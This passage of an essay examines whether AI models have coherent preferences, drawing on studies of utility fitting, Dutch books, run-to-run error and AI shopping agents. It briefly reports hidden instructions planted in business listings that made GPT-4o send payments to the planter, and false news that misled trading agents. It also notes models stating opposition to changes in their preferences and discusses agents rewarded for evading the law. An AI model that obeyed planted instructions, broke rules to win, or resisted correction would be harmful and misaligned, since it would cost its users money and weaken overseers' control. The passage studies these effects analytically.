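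If Pope is right, the argument from human incoherence is much weaker too, because anyone reassured that evolution left people inconsistent is relying on the same comparison as Yudkowsky. Turner's comparison weakens the argument less, because people also learn from rewards throughout their lives and remain inconsistent. But how inconsistent they remain depends on the feedback they get. An AI trained on millions of long tasks gets feedback more like the memorabilia dealers' than the gym members', at least for the mistakes those tasks expose.

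## Are trained AI models more coherent than people?

Researchers use "coherence" for three things when they test trained models. Some check whether a model's choices obey the axioms, as psychologists and economists have done with people. Others ask the same question in different words and see whether the answer stays the same. A third group runs a model on the same task many times and checks whether it goes wrong in the same way each time. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

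### Choosing between 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked most questions ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

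They then looked for a single set of utilities that would explain each model's answers. They treated the utility of an outcome as varying at random around an average μ with variance σ², so the chance that a model picks x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. If x has an average utility of 2, y has an average of 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x 84% of the time. The researchers fitted the utilities to some of a model's choices and used those utilities to predict the rest. The better the predictions, the closer the model is to having one consistent ranking.

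The predictions improved as models became more capable. For the largest models, the chance that their preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%, compared with 25% for a model that chose at random. Larger models also came closer to valuing gambles as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility over 60% of the time.

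The more capable models became more like people in how they chose between $1,000 now and a different sum later. Their answers fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of money falls steeply over the first few months of delay and slowly after that. Suppose a model values money t months away at 1/(1 + 0.1t) of its face value. It takes $1,000 now over $1,080 next month, because the later sum is worth only $982 to it. But it prefers $1,080 in 25 months to $1,000 in 24 months, because it values them at $309 and $294. Once the 24 months had passed, it would change its mind and take the $1,000, which is the same weakness that let Laibson's trader make money from a person.

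Mazeika and colleagues also asked each model about futures in which the model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. More capable models were more opposed to reversals of their strong preferences. An expected-utility maximiser would also oppose such reversals, which is why Soares and colleagues thought it would resist correction. Mazeika and colleagues note that these answers do not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

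A model's stated preferences may also have little effect on what it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. Some of these predictions were probably easy, because three of the four sets of outcomes were numbers of lives saved, and a model that prefers saving more lives will be consistent about many of them.

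Zhou and Ackerman then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won, and chose outcomes the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other language models, which did not know which outcome each piece was written for, preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51% of the time, no better than chance. The models were capable of better work, since pieces written after a direct appeal to try harder won 77% of the time. So a model can rank outcomes consistently in a questionnaire without working any harder for the ones it ranks highest.

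### The tests that people took

The budget-choice test from the Dutch study allows a more direct comparison with people. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, describes a 2023 experiment in which Yiting Chen and colleagues gave this kind of test to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The version that *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes is nearly the same as the Dutch one, with 100 points to divide between the two accounts in each of 25 rounds. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in all four kinds of decision tested. In separate experiments, the Dutch adults averaged 0.881 and the Chinese supermarket customers 0.941.

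A model can score high on this test without much thought. If it ignored the exchange rates and put 50 points in each account every time, it would score exactly 1, because those choices always maximize the product of the two payoffs. Andrews also points out that the test used only two goods and a fairly small number of budgets. Wen found in 2025 that telling a model to act as, say, a biotechnology expert made its budget choices substantially less consistent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes from this and similar work that models can look rational in some narrow areas and fragile in others.

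Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models on all four axioms. For continuity, they offered a certain $20 or a gamble that paid either $30 or $10, and raised the chance of the $30 from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points. A consistent model should switch to the gamble at some point and not switch back. Models that reasoned before answering obeyed the axioms more often than models that answered at once. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that models' choices between gambles were almost fully rational with step-by-step reasoning but noisy without it.

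However, Tak and colleagues told the models to maximise their monetary gain in the tests of continuity and independence. People who make the usual choices in Allais's gambles haven't been given that instruction, and many of them are content with their choices. The tests therefore show whether a model can follow an instruction to maximise, and are weaker evidence of how it would choose without one. Reasoning models did mostly choose the highest average payoff even without the instruction. But the models tested were small, and most of the detailed results come from one with four billion parameters.

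In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments with a stated average return and level of risk, without telling them what goal to pursue. The models ranked the investments almost perfectly transitively. But adding a third investment that was plainly worse than another could change how strongly a model favoured one of the original two, much as an unattractive third option shifted the choices of the honeybees and jays. Moving an option to a different place in the list could also change how much a model valued it. These effects rarely altered the ranking, and they changed the choices only when two investments were almost equally good. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not reason first. Tak and colleagues' results suggest that they might have done better if they had.

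Regenwetter and Birnbaum found few people with truly cyclic preferences, so models could not easily outdo people on transitivity. The models' advantage is clearer in the budget choices and in the reasoning models' tendency to choose the option with the highest average payoff.

### The same question in other words

A model that ranks everything consistently in one questionnaire may rank things differently when the questions are presented another way. Mazeika and colleagues tested for this in GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, and in its smaller version. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside long software logs. The models' utilities barely changed.

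The order of the options mattered in some close cases. GPT-4o answered "A" whether that stood for $3,000 or a car. It chose $10,000 over the car in either order, and it chose the car over $1,000. The researchers infer that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to pick something, so they average over the two orders.

The most disputed finding in *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. It favoured some countries over others when it had to express a preference, but when it could also answer that it had no preference, it did so for every pair. Khan and colleagues conclude that the form of the question largely creates such preferences. In a separate test with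 five models, they reversed the order of the possible answers to survey questions, or asked for numbers instead of worded answers. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than a standard deviation of the differences between real countries.

Both sets of answers about lives are coherent taken separately, because an agent can be indifferent between all countries or can rank them strictly. The inconsistency appears only when someone compares the two. It may also be smaller than the ten-to-one figure suggests. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of saving N lives in a country is a × ln(N) + b. If a is the same for two countries, one life in the first is worth this many in the second:

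e^((b₁ − b₂)/a)

If a model is sensitive to the number of lives, with an a of 1, a leaning of 0.23 towards the first country gives an exchange rate of about 1.3 to one. If it is barely sensitive to the number, with an a of 0.1, the same leaning gives ten to one. GPT-4o could therefore have a leaning too slight to show when it is allowed to be neutral, and the method would still turn it into a large difference in the value of lives.

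Recent findings differ on how much wording matters. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine models about flights, restaurants and consumer products, and found that the models' favourite answers held up when the wording and order changed. The choice of model made more difference than the wording. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports that wording can strengthen or suppress a preference, and that words of decision or judgement bring out stronger preferences than words about beauty or feelings. Both findings could be right if wording mostly changes how strong a preference is and seldom changes which option is preferred, as Buchanan and Foster found for the layout of a menu.

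Models, including some of the strongest of 2026, do worse with probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, among them Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. They showed each model a stock's recent returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range, putting each question in a separate conversation. One set of answers gave a 40% chance to one range, 38.33% to the range next to it and 81.67% to the two combined. Suppose a model will buy or sell bets at these prices, with each bet paying $1 if it wins. Someone can buy bets on the two separate ranges from it for 78.33 cents, sell it a bet on the combined range for 81.67 cents, and keep about 3.3 cents whatever the stock does. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and it exploits inconsistent probabilities the way a money pump exploits inconsistent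 preferences.

On average, a bettor could guarantee a profit of 0.2% of the money staked against the most coherent of the 15 models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and 20% against the least coherent. GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the person asking made irrelevant remarks, such as mentioning having had coffee that morning, and some remarks raised the guaranteed profit about tenfold. But when the researchers asked all 14 questions about a stock at once, the incoherence almost vanished. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students similarly tended to fix their contradictions once someone put them side by side. Andrews and Sarkar did not ask people the stock questions, so their results don't show whether people would do better.

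A model that predicted text perfectly would still contradict itself across languages, just as it would copy people's answers to the disease problem. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proves that if people writing in two languages affirm a claim at different rates, someone who speaks both can make a sure profit by betting against such a model.

### Errors that change from run to run

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used the word "incoherence" for something else. They wanted to know whether an AI that fails will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by acting erratically. They ran each model on the same task many times and split its error into bias² and variance, as in the example of the forager counting fruit, except that the variance here is between runs. They then defined:

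error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose two coding agents each write a program that has to pass ten automatic tests, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Both agents fail a fifth of the tests on average. Agent A fails the same two tests in every run. Its bias² is 1 on those two tests and 0 on the rest, an average of 0.2, and its variance is zero, so its error-incoherence is zero. Agent B passes each test in 80% of runs and fails different ones each time. On every test its bias² is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so its error-incoherence is 0.16/0.20, or 80%.

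A good agent can have high error-incoherence. If an agent's pass rate on each test rose from 20% to 80%, it would fail a quarter as often, but its error-incoherence would also rise from 20% to 80%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science questions, coding tasks and questions about safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions, which models reason about for longer, explain only part of this rise. Among runs on the same question, the longer half were much less consistent than the shorter half, though about as accurate. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in all of them except Claude Sonnet 4.

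In a comparison of Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. The larger models still made fewer errors there, but their bias fell faster than their variance.

Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They note that their tasks had clear right answers and that the models' training probably suited those tasks well. They worry that bias would come to dominate as models improved if developers rewarded the wrong thing. They also reduced variance by averaging many of o4-mini's answers to a question, but an agent acting in the world often cannot undo an action and try again.

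They also report a survey that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the team, first published in 2023. One group ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This fits Stanovich's view that more intelligent creatures have more preferences to keep consistent. But the survey recorded impressions, and people may know far more about a famous person's contradictions than about an animal's.

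Neither the survey nor the experiments measured violations of the axioms, which restrict what an agent prefers, not how reliably it gets it. A student who wants to answer every question correctly, but guesses differently each time she sits a hard exam, has consistent preferences and highly variable errors. The fruit trader, who makes the same three trades every time, has cyclic preferences and no variance. GPT-OSS-120B was also incoherent with little variance. In Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs, but its probabilities contradicted each other.

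An agent with one fixed goal and erratic execution would still have a reason to resist being switched off, but it would be worse at it. How much protection that offers depends on how long a task a model can do before its errors become erratic. Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, and newer ones succeed at many tasks that those models failed. Variance may still grow with length on the harder tasks that newer models fail, but the task lengths at which Claude Sonnet 4 became erratic are a poor guide to when a newer model would.

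## Does deployment punish an AI's incoherence more than markets punish a person's?

Faults that training leaves in an AI model start to cost money once people use the model to shop, trade and negotiate. People lose money through their own mistakes too, but they get paid again and mostly carry on as before. By contrast, one AI model may serve millions of customers, outsiders can test it as often as they like, and its developer can change or withdraw every copy at once.

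### One cent, a million times a day

Suppose a flaw in an agent's preferences costs one cent per exchange. A person who makes ten such exchanges a day loses $36.50 a year and will probably never notice. A model with the same flaw that handles a million exchanges a day loses $3.65 million a year.

Whether anybody notices the larger loss depends on who pays it. If a company uses the model for its own purchasing, the $3.65 million comes out of its profits, and an accountant may find it. If the model acts for 100,000 customers who each make ten exchanges a day, each still loses only $36.50 a year, and the developer loses business only from those who notice.

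In either case, the model is a far better target for an exploiter than the person is. If finding the flaw takes $5,000 worth of work, the exploiter would need 137 years to earn that back by trading against one person, but only half a day by trading against the model.

The flaw is also easier to find. Copies of a model have the same parameters, so a seller can question one copy in private and use the answers against all the others. The copies don't share information with each other. Andrews and Sarkar's models gave contradictory answers about share prices when each question came in a separate conversation, which is how a public service normally handles customers.

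Identical copies also make the same mistakes. If 1,000 people choose between two equally good shops on a whim, each shop gets 500 customers, give or take 30. If 1,000 copies of one model all lean towards the shop listed first, that shop may get every customer. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that these correlated mistakes don't cancel out across an economy, so biased AI buyers could distort prices. Different models can share a weakness too. *Fake News, Real Crashes*, a 2026 study of AI trading agents, reports that planting false news in what the agents read worked on four models from three companies. In the same study, one false claim succeeded every time when it named a source and never when the researchers removed the source.

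The developer also gets some advantages from scale. Detecting a fault that turns one success in a thousand into a failure takes 32 million scored attempts, which is about a month's traffic for a service with a million exchanges a day. Once the developer has a fix, it reaches every copy, whereas each gym member has to discover separately that they are overpaying.

### Is full immunity worth its cost?

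A large loss gives a developer a reason to fix the flaw that caused it, but not to remove every possible money pump. Bales argues that full immunity would probably not be worth the resources it required, even for AI as capable as people.

An exploitable preference does no harm until someone exploits it, and that person has to know about the preference, want to take advantage of it and be able to make the trades. An AI with cyclic preferences among rare minerals can't be exploited through them by people who own no minerals. Ordinary events could also lead an agent round a cycle without any adversary, but Bales thinks this justifies immunity only to a limited range of cases.

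Satisfying the axioms would not protect the AI from most real exploitation either. Fraudsters give people false information, investors profit from knowing more than others, and employers and armies use their power. All these methods work even on a perfect expected-utility maximiser.

Continuity, one of the four axioms, doesn't guard against a sure loss. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of some disaster, and still pay a penny when the chance was one in a billion. That may be a poor use of money, but each payment lowers the agent's risk, and Bales notes that nobody has found a true money pump against such an agent.

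However, the effort of making an AI consistent could instead go into teaching it more about financial markets, which might save it more money. Consistency also takes a great deal of computation. A shopping agent that distinguishes products by 30 yes-or-no features has over a billion possible products to rank, before it considers any gambles. It could use fewer features, but then it would miss differences its user cares about. Bales accepts that an agent could approximate consistency with a reasonable amount of effort and computation, so he doesn't treat this objection as decisive.

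If AIs help to build their successors, an incoherent AI may also have a reason not to make its successor coherent. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor with consistent preferences must lack at least one of these. If it prefers A to C instead, it will pay to swap C for A. The original AI prefers C to A, so it would see its successor as paying for something worse.

Bales concludes that development will push AI systems towards consistency, mainly in the situations they meet most often and especially where someone is likely to exploit them. Such a system might be consistent in most of its dealings with people and inconsistent elsewhere, so his conclusion is weaker than the one he criticises.

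Copying weakens one part of Bales's argument, because anyone who can use a model can find out its preferences, while one person's odd preferences are hard to discover. In a footnote, he says an adversary might obtain an AI's source code, but leaves open how much that would matter. His claim that exploiters have easier methods than money pumps is better supported, because experiments with AI shopping agents have found many such methods.

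### How to sell to an AI

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shopping site that showed eight products in two rows of four. They asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to buy one, and randomized the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels.

All three models favoured the top row. To express this in money, the researchers fitted a score to each model's choices, which rises when a product is in the top row and falls with the logarithm of its price. The price increase that exactly cancels the advantage of the top row is then a factor of:

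e^(top-row effect / price effect)

For Claude Sonnet 4 this is e^(1.224/1.623), or about 2.1, so a $20 stapler in the bottom row would be as likely to be chosen as the same stapler at $42 in the top row. For GPT-4.1 the factor is 1.9, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash it is 1.17. The formula implies this doubling, but a model shown both staplers side by side might well pick the cheaper one.

A preference for the top row is not necessarily a mistake, since real shops often put their best products there. The same defence applies to favouring products labelled "Overall Pick", a label that raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%. It doesn't apply to simple errors of comparison. When one of several otherwise identical products was 1% cheaper, GPT-4o failed to choose it more than 25% of the time. Over a million purchases of a $20 product, this error would waste about $50,000,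 or five cents per purchase.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much a sentence in a product listing is worth to a seller. They showed models two equally good pairs of headphones or coffee machines, added or reworded a sentence in one listing, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Six of the added sentences and rewordings won at least 95% of choices when prices were equal, but the price increases needed to cancel them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. One of the largest came from describing a product with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" when the other listing said that one in ten returned it. The two descriptions state the same fact, so this is a framing effect. However, the models had to answer with one word, and they might have recognized that the descriptions were equivalent if they could have reasoned first.

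A seller can use AI to find wording that sells better to AI buyers. Allouah and colleagues gave a seller's AI the sales figures for a product and its rivals, then had it rewrite the product's description without inventing features. A single rewrite raised the product's market share by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on which model was buying. Most rewrites made no detectable difference, but the best added over 20 points.

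Agents that talk to sellers have other weaknesses. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built, in which AI agents buy meals and building work for customers from agents acting for businesses. When the market gave them the three best-matching businesses, some models came close to the best possible result for their customers. But all the models strongly favoured the first offer, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, and some never waited for a second. Taking the first offer does the customer no harm if all the offers are equally good, but an agent that doesn't wait can't know whether they are. A business in such a market would gain more by answering quickly than by charging less.

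When the agents' searches returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw.

An AI agent can overpay when its customer gives it a large budget. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reports that buying agents with large budgets tended to accept a seller's price as soon as it fell below the budget, instead of pushing for a better one. Agents can also lose value by taking too long to agree. In simulated supply contracts where the seller made the first offer, the AI agents in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reached a deal 99% of the time but took about three rounds, twice as many as ideal bargainers would have needed. After accounting for the value lost to delay, they secured 66% of the possible value, compared with 93% for ideal bargainers.

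None of the sellers in these studies led an agent through a series of trades that ended where it began. A shop probably could, by moving products between rows and charging a fee for each exchange, but it is much simpler to charge more for whatever is in the top row. The losses resemble those of the hotel guests who overlooked the price of parking.

### Do developers remove the biases?

Developers seem to be getting rid of some of them. Allouah and colleagues found that newer models were better at picking the cheapest of several identical products, and that the latest ones almost never broke a plain instruction about budget, colour or brand. In the Microsoft market, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to fake awards, invented reviews and hidden instructions in business descriptions. Hidden instructions often made GPT-4o, an older model, send all its payments to the business that planted them.

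Sensitivity to order has lasted longer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted the fake awards but still took the first offer every time in some conditions. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models that looked things up before answering. Changing only whether the document supporting the right answer or the one supporting a wrong answer came first shifted nine models' answers by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. The tenth, Anthropic's Fable, had too many missing responses to tell. When the researchers supplied all the evidence in full at the start, they detected an order effect in only one model. Asking all the questions together likewise removed most of the incoherence in the share prices.

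One plausible reason for the difference is that a developer can easily recognise a payment to a fraudulent restaurant as a failure and train against it. But buying a reasonable stapler from the top row looks fine in any single conversation, and the bias toward the top row appears only when someone compares thousands of choices.

Updating a model can also replace one bias with another. During Allouah and colleagues' study, Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview had slightly favoured the bottom row, but the release clearly favoured the top one. Some products lost about 25 percentage points of market share although nothing about them had changed. But updates also limit how long an exploit lasts. If the developer replaced the model after 90 days, a seller who found the one-cent flaw would earn $900,000 and then have to look for another flaw.

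In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) explains how an attempt to become more coherent could fail in a similar way. An agent prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. It still prefers apples to oranges and pears to apples, so its preferences still form a cycle. Grace thinks that such failures are probably rarer than successes.

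Users can reduce these biases through their instructions. Telling Claude Sonnet 4 to ignore a product's position hardly helped. By the same formula as before, the top row had been worth a 105% higher price to the model, and it was still worth 80%. When the instructions also said that the user was price-sensitive, it was worth only 11%. Allouah and colleagues stress that some position bias remained, but the model would no longer accept a much higher price for the top row. The agents were easiest to exploit when nobody had told them what the user wanted.

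### What buyers of AI agents pay for

Companies also put pressure on AI agents by no longer using the ones that do badly. Grace doubts that this pressure always favours agents closer to expected-utility maximisers. People want an agent that can work out for itself how to reach a goal, but a maximiser with a slightly wrong goal may do things its owner hates. As minor, anecdotal evidence, she suggests that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. If she is right, deferential agents that stay within their instructions could have a commercial advantage.

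Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects competition to have the opposite effect. An agent that obeys the rule "don't break the law" has fewer options than one that obeys "don't get caught breaking the law", so companies using the second kind may beat companies using the first. He adds that an agent can spread merely by seeming useful. Grace and Hendrycks could both be right, but about different rules, because Grace describes employers who care about surprises that hurt them, while Hendrycks describes companies that break rules at other people's expense.

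Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of selection in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Each run had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units of money for submitting any answer. Agents started with 1,000 units, and each one that went bankrupt was replaced by an agent with a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. Nobody told the agents about the money or whether their answers were right.

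In one market, a wrong answer cost an agent 500 units, so it had to be right 80% of the time to break even. The first agents were right 37% of the time and lost an average of 215 units a round, a rate that would bankrupt a typical agent in the fifth round. By the last round, accuracy had risen to 94%.

The other market did not penalize wrong answers but charged agents one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. Their average output fell from 309 tokens to 160, and their accuracy from 37% to 10%. The successful prompts contained instructions such as "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final round descended from a single original prompt.

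Some of the gain in the first market came from something other than selection. When the researchers removed agents at random instead, accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, perhaps because the model tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. With only ten runs, that rise could also have been luck. The fall in the second market is clearer evidence of selection because it went against this drift.

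The market that charged for tokens made the agents worse at arithmetic because nobody paid for correct answers. Charging for tokens would discourage one form of incoherence, converting data in a circle, because that uses tokens and achieves nothing. But comparing options carefully uses tokens too, and Tak and colleagues found that models that reason before answering obey the axioms more often. Where customers pay by the token and seldom check the results, competition could make AI agents less coherent.
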